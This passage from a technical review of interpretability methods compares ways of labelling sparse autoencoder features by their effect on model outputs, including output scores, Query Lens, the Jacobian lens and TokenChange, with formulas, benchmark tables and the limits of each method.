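Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is 0.9996 even for a token ranked 100th. In practice, the score is the gain in probability of whichever token on the list ranks highest. The "hair" feature scores 0.81, which means that under strong steering one "hair" token has about four-fifths of the probability. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005, although its input score is 0.82. Both features have readable lists, but only the "hair" list describes an effect on the output.

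The push is much stronger than anyone would use to get sensible text, so low scores are more informative than high ones. If none of the 20 tokens becomes likely even with such a strong push, the list is a poor guide to steering. Even a threshold of 0.01 excludes about 60% of the features. The remaining 40% can't be compared directly with the quarter of features that Liu and Deng reported, because the output score doesn't require the tokens to have anything in common, and neither study counted the features that meet both standards.

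The scores change with depth, which helps explain the high pass rates at both ends of the Gemma models. In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tend to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in between score low on both. Many readable lists in early layers therefore seem to show what the feature responds to, while lists in late layers seem to show what it promotes.

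A few features that score high on both show that a list can mislead even when an intervention confirms it. Nearly all the top tokens of one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B are forms of "contact" in various languages, but when Arad and colleagues amplified the feature, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses". Because "lenses" is also near the bottom of the list, the feature has a respectable output score of 0.22. Another feature has "mission" at the top of its list but makes the model write "statement". The score rises if even one listed token becomes likely, whether or not that token fits the theme an explainer would pick out.

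### What filtering does for steering

If the output score identifies lists that describe real effects, steering should work better with high-scoring features. Arad and colleagues first tested this by generating up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counting how many came from the feature's list. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text with no filter and 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. The filter also helped when they started with only late-layer features, so its benefit did not come only from selecting late layers.

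This test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that the output score is based on. It does show that the next-token prediction after one short prompt is a useful guide to longer texts after other prompts.

A more independent test came from AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 for whether they contain the intended concept, are fluent and follow the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a failure on any one of them pulls it down sharply. AxBench had found SAE features poor for steering. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

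| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns a direction from labeled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the SAE scores published in AxBench, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run scored higher than those, perhaps because of different instructions or a different rating model. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

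AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept. The filtered averages therefore cover only concepts with a suitable feature, while the published figures for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting cover the full set. The result is good evidence that the output score helps in choosing among features, but weaker evidence that SAE steering matches supervised methods in general.

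Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used the output score, with a threshold of 0.001, as one of several filters in a procedure that labels SAE features by matching their activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the selected features came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but remained below prompting. Because the procedure used other filters too, this result can't be credited to the output score alone.

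### Predicting the effect without steering

Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring a large dictionary takes a long time. Several studies from 2026 therefore looked for ways to predict the results of steering before running it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides the best support for projections, using steering directions built from examples instead of SAE features. For a concept with two possible answers, the direction is the average activation on prompts with one answer minus the average on prompts with the other. Across 24 concepts, the projection's score for the target token correlated (0.73–0.84 in three models) with the rise in that token's probability under steering. The logit lens's accuracy, meaning the share of prompts on which it recovered the right answer from a middle layer, was a stronger predictor.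 Measured at the best layer, it correlated with the strongest steering effect at 0.86–0.91 in five models.

These conditions were favorable because every answer was a single token and the directions were built to separate the two answers. When Billa compared five groups of more varied tasks, from arithmetic to analogies, the correlation between logit lens accuracy and steering fell to 0.18 and was not significant. SAE features are at least as varied as these tasks and are not designed around a target token.

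*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied 300 SAE features in each of four models. It measured whether steering with a feature changed the logits in the same way across contexts, and how many later features the steering disturbed. The overall size of the feature's projection was the best single predictor of disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.46, and in the small model Pythia 70M, with a correlation of 0.39. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how closely the feature's direction resembled its neighbors in the dictionary. Predictions were weakest in Gemma 2 2B.

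Selecting features by a combination of properties worked better than selecting them by the projection alone. In Llama, the features Duan selected by the combination disturbed fewer other features per unit of effect (0.21, against 0.28 for those predicted to do worst), while selecting by the projection alone brought no significant benefit. The size of a projection therefore gives some information about side effects, but not enough to screen features by itself.

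Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features with close neighbors in the dictionary tended to need a weaker push, with a correlation as strong as −0.55, though they tested only one behavior, refusal. For small pushes, a general method is to estimate the effect from the model's gradients, which take the later layers into account. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that this estimate closely matched the measured effect, but that the match weakened as the push grew.

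### When the list has no theme

A feature with a jumbled list may still be meaningful. The criteria may have missed the theme, as they would with a list of colors, or the feature may promote something that is hard to see in ten tokens, such as words without a leading space. In the middle of a network, the information may also be present but not yet line up with the vocabulary. Billa gave Gemma 2 2B sequences such as days of the week. A small trained network could recover the next item from layer 5 more than 90% of the time, but the logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18.

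A feature without a readable list may still have an effect. Liu and Deng also projected decoder directions onto the weights that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest matches among the other features received more than 95% of its simulated attention. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features were specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. Removing specialists changed the head's attention far more than removing controls did, with median KL divergences of 0.010–0.246 compared with less than 0.002. In the Gemma models, features without a readable list tended to have stronger attention scores than those with one, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

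Some features matter to the output but don't promote a fixed set of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that are active when the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt. The right answer differs from prompt to prompt, so these features have no single word to promote. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of random words and the model had to supply the right label. Removing nine features together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

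The same study removed individual features in many contexts and checked whether the logits changed in a consistent direction. Only 3 of 239 copying and rule-following features passed. Features linked to facts about cities passed no more often, with 14 of 1,167 in one SAE and 5 of 7,715 in another. The test was strict, and many features showed no clear pattern, but the results suggest that one token list will rarely capture everything a middle-layer feature does.

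An incoherent list shows only that the feature's direct effect on the logits doesn't favor one group of words that a reader can recognize. A label written from such a list is probably the explainer's invention. The list can't distinguish a feature that does nothing useful from one that directs attention or copies words, and telling them apart requires running the model.

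## Counting effects that pass through later layers

VocabProj gives a feature's direct effect, which is the change it would make to the logits if it didn't change the output of any later layer. This leaves out the indirect effect, which arises because a feature that changes the residual stream also changes what later attention and MLP layers add to it. A feature at the end of the network has almost no indirect effect, but an early feature may act mainly through later layers. Those layers can also cancel or reverse the direct effect, in which case the projection gives the wrong description of how the feature changes the output.

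Two methods from 2026, Query Lens and the Jacobian lens, use the same piece of calculus to add an estimate of the indirect effect to the token list.

### The two effects in formulas

Suppose part of a network turns a vector $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. Its Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when only input $j$ changes:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

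Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change $\delta$ in the input estimates the change in the output. The Jacobian depends on the text the model is reading, just as the slope of a curve depends on where one measures it. The estimate gets worse as $\delta$ grows.

Now add a little of a feature's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream. The next block (an attention or MLP layer) adds its own result to the stream, so the change leaving the block is $d + J_1 d$, or $(I + J_1)d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. After a second block it is

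$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,d = d + J_1 d + J_2 d + J_2 J_1 d$$

The first term is the direct effect. The other three are indirect effects, which pass through the first block, the second block, or both in turn. For any number of later blocks, and leaving out normalization, the change in the logits per unit of the feature's activation $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logits}}{\partial a} = \underbrace{W_U\,d}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W_U\Big[\prod_k (I+J_k) - I\Big]d}_{\text{indirect}}$$

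Each block above a feature doubles the number of paths to the output. A feature at the end of the first layer of GPT-2 small has 22 blocks above it, so it has about 4.2 million paths, of which VocabProj counts one.

Later layers can greatly change a feature's effect on the output. Suppose a single later block responds to the toy feature $(2, 0, -1)$ by adding $(-3, 2, 1)$.

| Token | Direct | Indirect | Total |
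|---|---|---|---|
| war | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| trade | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| the | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| peace | −2 | 5 | 3 |

VocabProj would put "war" first and "peace" last. Turning the feature up slightly would do the opposite.

### Query Lens

In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) turned this formula into a method for describing SAE features. They call a feature's encoder vector its key and its decoder direction its value, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. The method has one variant for keys and one for values.

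The value variant produces the output-side list:

1. Run the model on sample text and store its activations, since the Jacobians depend on them.
2. Start with $u = d$ and move up through the later blocks, replacing $u$ with $u + J_k u$ at each one.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix and take the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

Standard software can compute $J_k u$ without building the matrix $J_k$. One pass through the later layers therefore adds up the effects along all the paths, however many there are.

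The key variant works backwards from the encoder vector to the input embeddings. It lists the tokens that would raise the feature's activation most if they replaced the current token. Lee and colleagues measure the activation before the SAE's threshold, because after the threshold the slope is zero whenever the feature is off. This gives an input-side description of the feature without a search for activating texts.

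Lee and colleagues tested both variants on GPT-2 small, two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 3 1.7B, with 100 features from each layer they studied. To score the output-side lists, they steered with each feature at matched strengths of 0.25 and 0.5 after 100 neutral openings. They then counted how many of the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking were on the method's list.

Their baselines included the tuned lens, which adds a trained map for each layer. Researchers train this map to make the decoded activations match the model's final prediction. These are the average percentages of the 25 tokens that each method found:

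| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the decoder direction | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 12.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Removing the feature | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| TokenChange (best of three settings) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens, value variant | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Query Lens performed best in every model, but the gains were small. In GPT-2 small, it found just under four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted, while projection found about three. The advantage over projection is clear in GPT-2 small and the smaller Gemma model, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other two models. All the methods missed most of the promoted tokens.

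The key variant made a much larger difference on the input side. In GPT-2 small, its list contained 39% of the tokens on which the features were most active, while the list from projecting the encoder vector contained 8%. In the other models, the figures were 14–22% for the key variant and 1–2% for the projection.

The lists also became easier to read. GPT-5 nano rated each list from 0 to 10 on how well it centered on a single theme, and the average for output-side lists rose from 4.1–5.1 under projection to 5.3–7.0 under Query Lens. Feature 4209 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small is one of the clearest cases. Its projection list begins with "resil", "soDeliveryDate", a row of angle brackets, "Haram" and "SCP", and scored 3. Its Query Lens list, whose top tokens include "forestry", "deforestation", "forests", "WWF" and "zoo", scored 9.

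In some cases, the steered text matched the list from Query Lens. For feature 8824 in layer 2 of the same model, Query Lens lists "FreeBSD", "cryptographic", "Linux" and "crypto". When Lee and colleagues steered with this feature, the model wrote about Linux tools and "the crypto game market".

### Where the correction helps

If indirect effects explain these gains, the gains should be largest for features far from the output. Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 features at each of four depths in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. They also tried a first-order version, which counts only the direct path and the paths through exactly one later block.

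| Layer | Projection | First-order | Full Query Lens | Relative variance of the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layer 7, both corrections found more than four times as many promoted tokens as projection. At layer 22, plain projection did best.

The last column helps explain the pattern. It measures how much the vector that reaches the final layer differs from one piece of text to another. A value of 0 means the vector is always the same. At 0.89, the average vector accounts for only 11% of the mean squared length, so most of the feature's estimated effect depends on context. Every path through a later block adds some of this variation, and long paths add more. Near the output, the indirect effects are so small that including them adds more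 noise than useful information.

The first-order version varied much less (0.32 at layer 7) and matched or beat the full version at all four depths. Lee and colleagues consider it a reasonable default, but no version was best for every feature. Choosing the best version for each feature in hindsight would have added another 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Even then, the score at layer 7 would have been only 5.9%, so a label for an early feature is still a rough guide to what steering will do.

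### How later layers read a feature

The same calculation gives each later layer's separate response to a feature, $J_k d$. These responses differ a great deal from layer to layer, although the feature adds the same vector to the stream each time. To explain this, Lee and colleagues propose the subspace channel hypothesis, which holds that each layer reads only a small set of directions in the stream, its channel, and responds to the part of the feature that lies within that channel.

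To test this, they took 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and computed how later layers responded. For each of the 66 pairs of source and destination layers, they fitted a linear map from features to responses, limited to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The maps explained 57% of the squared size of the responses to held-out features.

They then compared the subspaces of the maps on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Maps to the same destination layer had an average overlap of 0.57, even when they started from different layers. Maps to different destinations averaged 0.15, not far above the 0.08 expected for random subspaces of this size. Overlap was also lower when the destination layers were further apart.

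The results show that each layer has a characteristic way of responding, but they support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. The compared subspaces are the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses and so describe where a layer writes. The hypothesis is about where a layer reads, which corresponds to the row spaces. The restriction to 64 dimensions was also part of the method, not a finding, and the maps left 43% of the held-out responses unexplained.

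### The Jacobian lens

Query Lens carries one feature at a time through the network. The Jacobian lens instead computes one matrix per layer in advance, and the matrix then works for any vector at that layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find out which words a model's activations dispose it to say. For layer $\ell$, they average the Jacobian of the final residual stream over a corpus:

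$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position where the change occurs and $t'$ is the same position or any later one, so the average includes effects on words the model might say later. The corpus was 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Reading an activation means multiplying it by $J_\ell$, then normalizing and unembedding as usual. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

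Averaging is meant to separate a model's general tendency to produce a word from how it uses an activation in one context. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate steps that other lenses missed. On a question that required identifying Mars and then giving its color, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens gave fragments until more than halfway through the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% through, without showing the intermediate steps. On questions of this kind, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

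Applying the lens to a feature takes one extra multiplication. The scores are

$$w = W_U\,J_\ell\,d_i$$

and an explainer can label the top tokens as it would for VocabProj. This is closely related to Query Lens. Carrying $d_i$ through the network on many texts and averaging the results gives the same answer as averaging the Jacobians first and then multiplying by $d_i$. The methods still differ in their sample texts and in which token positions they count.

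Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to SAE decoder directions to sort features by how strongly they align with the lens's token directions. They measured alignment by the kurtosis of the lens scores, which is high when a few tokens stand out. The next MLP layer amplified the most aligned features most strongly, which suggests later layers make particular use of them. But only a small fraction of features were aligned, and low-level syntax and bookkeeping dominated the rest, so even the corrected token list may have no clear theme for most features. The lens also gave noisy readings in roughly the first third of the network, where a correction to the plain projection would be most useful.

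Gurnee and colleagues' analysis may explain why the tuned lens helped so little with features in Lee and colleagues' test. The tuned lenses in that test predicted the models' outputs from whole activations much better than the logit lens did. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure on features to training the lenses on whole activations, which are sums of many features. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage came from a constant added to every input, which carries no information about any particular feature. If the lenses for the smaller models in Lee and colleagues' test were similar, this would explain why their scores were so close to those of plain projection.

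### Dependence on the corpus

A lens may reflect the text it was fitted to as well as the model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to English, Chinese and German text and applied them to the same activations. In Ministral 3 8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token for 64–100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%. These results complicate using a lens to judge which language a model "thinks" in.

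Feature labels are probably affected less. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. An explainer told to ignore differences in language would write the same label for both. To look for such shared content, He and colleagues split the unembedding matrix into sparse features and checked which one contributed most to each lens's top token. When the two lenses had different top tokens, the main contributor was still the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. In the other cases, the difference may go beyond translation.

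Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the distribution of their corpus and saw no meaningful improvement over the default. Lee and colleagues repeated Query Lens on three samples from the Pile, a large, mostly English collection of text. In GPT-2 small, about 89% of the tokens that appeared on any of a feature's three output-side lists appeared on all three. But the samples came from one collection, and He and colleagues' same-language lenses also agreed with one another. The test therefore shows that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't show that a different kind of text would give the same list.

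### A linear map for a nonlinear network

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines what the Jacobian lens loses by replacing many nonlinear layers with one matrix. It compares the lens with the least-squares linear fit from intermediate activations to final ones. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of this fit. One error arises because real activations aren't Gaussian, and the other because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen 3 8B, both errors were larger in earlier layers, which may help explain the lens's poor readings there.

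The first error matters less for describing a feature's effect than it might seem. The least-squares map is the best predictor of the output, but it can rely on correlations that an intervention would break. The average Jacobian estimates what a small intervention does. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and they attribute this to its measuring causes.

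Curvature is a real problem for labels, because the estimated effect may not hold for a strong push. Averaging adds another difficulty. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyzes which directions survive it by writing the average as $J_\ell = U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. For a token with unembedding vector $w_q$, a feature's score is then

$$w_q \cdot J_\ell\,d = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(w_q \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot d)$$

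The weight $\sigma_i$ is large for directions $v_i$ that produce a strong and consistent response across texts. Responses that change sign between texts largely cancel. A feature that promotes "war" in half its contexts and suppresses it in the other half could therefore have a score near zero, even though it affects the output in all of them.

Yan and colleagues suggest averaging only over the positions where the Jacobian is largest, since a few pairs of positions account for most of its total squared size. Using the top 10–20% of positions made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts. This reduces noise from unimportant positions, but the lens is still a single linear map and still scores only single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes the second limitation for all these lenses. In Gurnee and colleagues' work, for instance,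 "blackmail" showed up only as "black".

### What the corrections cost

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per feature. Both corrections need text, though it can be ordinary text on which the feature never activates.

Query Lens needs no fitting, but each feature requires a pass through the later layers on the sample text. Lee and colleagues used a sample of 1,024 × 32 tokens. This takes little compute for a few features but a lot for a whole dictionary.

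The Jacobian lens, by contrast, takes little computation to use but a lot to set up. Once the matrix exists, using it in GPT-2 small would add only about 1.5% to the arithmetic of a projection. Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per passage for every dimension of the residual stream, although each pass covers all the layers. Fitting a lens for Qwen 3.5 9B with 100 passages took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one A40 GPU, and they estimate 110 hours for the 1,000 passages in the original recipe. A smaller corpus may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as ten passages. SAEs usually have many more features than the stream has dimensions, so for a full dictionary, computing the matrix once should take less computation than carrying every feature through the network separately.

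## Listing the tokens whose probabilities change under steering

The Jacobian methods estimate a feature's effect from slopes, so they are least reliable for large changes to the feature. Steering methods instead change the feature, run the model and record which tokens become more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, TokenChange, does this on random text and averages the results. Paulo and colleagues steer the model only where the feature is already active, and show the explainer the results for each prompt separately. These differences matter because a feature can promote a token in one context and suppress it in another.

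### TokenChange

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, taken from the Pile, and record the logits at all 1,024 positions.
2. Clamp the feature to a fixed activation $m$ and run the same prompts again.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all positions and prompts.
4. Give the 20 tokens at the top of this ranking and the 20 at the bottom to the explainer, GPT-4o mini, which writes the label.

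With $\ell(t)$ for the logit of token $t$, the third step computes

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{positions}}\big[\ell_{\text{steered}}(t)-\ell_{\text{clean}}(t)\big]$$

The prompts are unrelated to the feature, which is usually inactive on them, so clamping mostly raises its activation from zero to $m$. Researchers therefore don't have to search for texts that activate the feature, and TokenChange needs far less computation than MaxAct. The drawback is that most measurements come from text on which the feature would otherwise be inactive.

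For one feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the TokenChange label describes time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, along with some programming or markup elements. The feature's VocabProj label also describes days, weeks and months, while its activation-based label describes political events and milestones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that TokenChange and VocabProj labels were often similar, and the two methods scored about equally when a judge matched labels to steered text. The labels can be similar in early layers too. For a feature in layer 3, both describe genres of storytelling or entertainment.

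### What running the model adds

TokenChange measures a feature's total effect, including its effects through later layers. In the earlier toy example, where a later block more than canceled the direct effect on "war", TokenChange would show the net fall. It also uses the model's actual normalization at each position, so the size of a change is meaningful.

Query Lens and the Jacobian lens also include indirect effects, but they assume that the effect grows in proportion to the steering strength. Suppose a feature directly raises the logit of "war" by 1 per unit of activation. A neuron in a later layer does nothing until the feature's activation passes 2, then lowers that logit by 3 for each further unit. The slope at zero is +1, so a linear estimate for an activation of 5 is +5, but the true change is $5 - 3 \times 3 = -4$. TokenChange would correctly report −4 at $m = 5$ but +2 at $m =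 2$, so its list describes the feature at the strength used in the test.

Like VocabProj, the method doesn't separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. It also ranks tokens by how much their logits change, so a token whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.04% can rank above one whose probability rises from 10% to 23%.

### Steering where the feature is already active

Paulo and colleagues rank tokens by how much their probability rises in contexts that activate the feature. For each feature, they collect 40 passages of 64 tokens, eight from each fifth of the feature's activation range, so that the sample includes both weak and strong activations. They cut each passage off at the first token on which the feature is active. They use ten of the resulting prompts to write the label and the other 30 to test it.

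For each of the ten prompts, they increase the feature's activation at the last token and list the tokens that gain the most probability. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, receives each prompt with its list. One example in its instructions is a feature that promotes numbers. After "Given 4x is less than 10," the probability of "4" rises by 0.11 and that of "10" by 0.04. After "For some reason", the probability of "one" rises the most, by 0.14. The example labels this feature "numbers".

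This example shows why it helps to keep the prompts. A ranking by probability favors tokens that were already plausible, so each list partly reflects its prompt. The word "one" is among the few numbers that can naturally follow "For some reason". An explainer given the prompts can allow for this and look for what the lists have in common.

This format suits the "reputation" feature described earlier because the lists have an obvious theme that the prompts lack. The feature is number 157 of 131,072 in an SAE for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

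Unlike TokenChange, the method that chooses activating prompts needs enough of them, so the researchers exclude any feature that is active on fewer than 200 of their 10 million tokens. In this SAE, about 30% of the features in an average layer were active on no more than 200 tokens.

### Scoring a label against steered text

To test a label, Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier it is to guess from steered text than from unsteered text. For each of the 30 scoring prompts, the model generates one continuation of up to eight tokens without steering and one with it. Steering adds to the feature's activation from the last token of the prompt onward. They then give Llama 3.1 8B each passage, followed by an unfinished sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and compute the probability that it would complete the sentence with the label.

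With $z$ for the label, $x$ for a prompt, $g$ for ordinary text and $i$ for steered text, the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Suppose the label "numbers" has a probability of 0.2% after the ordinary passage and 1.5% after the steered one. The prompt then contributes $\ln(1.5/0.2)$, or about 2, to the average. A score of zero means steering made the label no easier to guess. Since both passages continue the same prompt, a label that only describes the prompt's topic scores near zero.

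The researchers steer at matched strength so that the scores are comparable, and they use two controls. The first is an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions, where the 50 most active directions on each token count as active. It tests whether pushing the model in any direction produces an effect that an explainer could label. The second control shuffles the real labels among the features in a layer. It tests whether steered text makes any label more likely, perhaps because the text is odd.

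In layer 32, trained features with their own labels scored higher than either control. The gap between trained and random features was larger under stronger steering. Random features had no explainable effect even in late layers, so being close to the output does not by itself give a direction an explainable effect. Because the scoring prompts are separate from those used to write the label, a good score shows that the label also applies in other contexts where the feature is active.

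Average scores rise in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Steering strength is matched to move the output distribution by the same amount in every layer, so early features don't score lower simply because their effects are weaker. Their effects are harder to summarize in a few words.

### What a slight correlation can support

As mentioned earlier, features in layer 32 with poor activation-based labels tend to have effects that are easier to explain. This finding is based on intervention scores, which correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing scores of the features' activation-based labels.

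A slight correlation is weak evidence about any one feature. Suppose the correlation were −0.2 and both scores were normally distributed. About 56% of the features with below-median fuzzing scores would have above-median intervention scores, compared with 44% of the rest. A poor activation-based label would therefore predict a readable effect only a little better than chance.

The practical case for output-side labels, however, depends only on there being enough features with poor activation-based labels and readable effects. There could be many of these even if the two scores were unrelated, and Paulo and colleagues did find many in layer 32. The negative correlation adds only that the two kinds of label succeed on somewhat different features.

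The comparison also doesn't show which kind of label is better. Fuzzing measures accuracy and intervention scoring measures a change in log probability, so only the ranking of features within each is comparable. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the activation-based labels. The correlation was largely absent in the last layer, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

### Opposite effects cancel in an average

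TokenChange reduces 1,024 measurements per token to one number. The following table shows what this can hide, with invented logit changes for two prompts.

| Token | Change on prompt A | Change on prompt B | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| price | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| apple | +5 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

The feature multiplies the odds of "war" by about 55 on prompt A and divides them by 55 on prompt B, so the average change for "war" is zero and TokenChange would leave it out of both lists. "Apple" ranks first even though the feature suppresses it on prompt B. The average describes the feature's effect on both prompts only for "price".

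Besides cancellation, averaging can hide large effects that occur at few positions. If a feature raises "war" by 10 logits at 50 of the 1,024 positions and has no effect on it elsewhere, the average increase is about 0.5, so a token that rises by 0.6 everywhere would rank higher. The rare effect may be the more important one, since random prompts include few of the contexts where the feature would naturally be active.

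Paulo and colleagues' format keeps some of this information. For the feature in the table, the list for prompt A would include "war" but the list for prompt B would not. The lists contain only increases, so they would not show that steering suppressed the word on prompt B. The format could also help describe a feature that makes the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Each prompt's list would contain a different word, but an explainer given the prompts might detect that each word had already appeared in its prompt, a pattern that averaging over prompts would hide.

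### How consistent are the effects?

Averaging hides more when a feature's effects vary more between passages. Duan measured this variation by adding one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of many passages, only some of which activated the feature. Each passage gave a vector of logit changes, with one entry per vocabulary token. Duan then computed the absolute cosine similarity between each vector and the feature's average vector. A value of 1 means the two vectors lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

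These are the results for the groups of 25 to 32 features that Duan steered on new text:

| Model | Average cosine | Where the steering took place |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80–0.88 | one layer before the end |
| GPT-2 small | 0.54–0.61 | four layers before the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.22 | about halfway through |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17–0.21 | about halfway through |

The average direction accounts for 72% of the squared size of a change when the cosine is 0.85, but only 4% when it is 0.2. Ignoring signs can make effects look more consistent than they are, because a reversed effect then counts as consistent. Effects may vary more in the larger models because more layers follow the point where steering is applied, but the models and their SAEs also differ in other ways, so Duan's results can't separate these causes.

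Low values like these don't prove that a list of top tokens would be unstable, because the measure covers the whole vocabulary and a label uses only the tokens at the extremes. In Llama, a typical vector of changes had a length of about 12.8 over roughly 128,000 tokens, or only about 0.04 per token. Suppose a feature raised the same 20 tokens by 0.6 in every passage, and the rest of the change was unpredictable. Those 20 tokens would rise far more than the others, so an explainer would get the same list each time. But they would account for only 7.2 of a total squared length of 164, which gives a cosine of about 0.2.

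*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, published in July 2026, introduced a more detailed test called feature-effect geometry analysis. Like the cosine measure, it compares whole vectors of logit changes, but the researchers remove the feature instead of amplifying it, and only in contexts where it is active. They run the model once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature, then measure how the logits differ. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference comes from the feature.

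They do this in up to 64 contexts per feature and require at least eight with a measurable effect. If $\Delta_i$ is the vector of logit changes in context $i$, the consistency of a feature over $n$ contexts is the average cosine between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A feature has one consistent effect if $C$ is at least 0.80. Opposite changes have a cosine of −1, so a feature that does one thing in half its contexts and the reverse in the other half fails this test. The researchers then check whether the changes lie along one line but point in opposite directions, form several tight groups, or stay within a few dimensions.

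Only 3 of 239 copying and rule-following features passed this test, the strict one mentioned earlier. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns. Across the study's three SAEs, 25 of the 10,632 features that were linked to facts about cities passed. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some structure in a few dimensions.

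The affected tokens should vary for features that copy, since the copied word changes from prompt to prompt. The researchers suggest that the effect of a factual feature may also change with grammar and phrasing. For example, removing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely in one prompt and "Spanish" in another.

Clean reversals of the kind in the table above were also rare. Only 14 of the 10,632 factual features had changes that lay along one line and pointed in both directions. Effects more often scatter in many directions, and averaging them keeps whatever small part they share.

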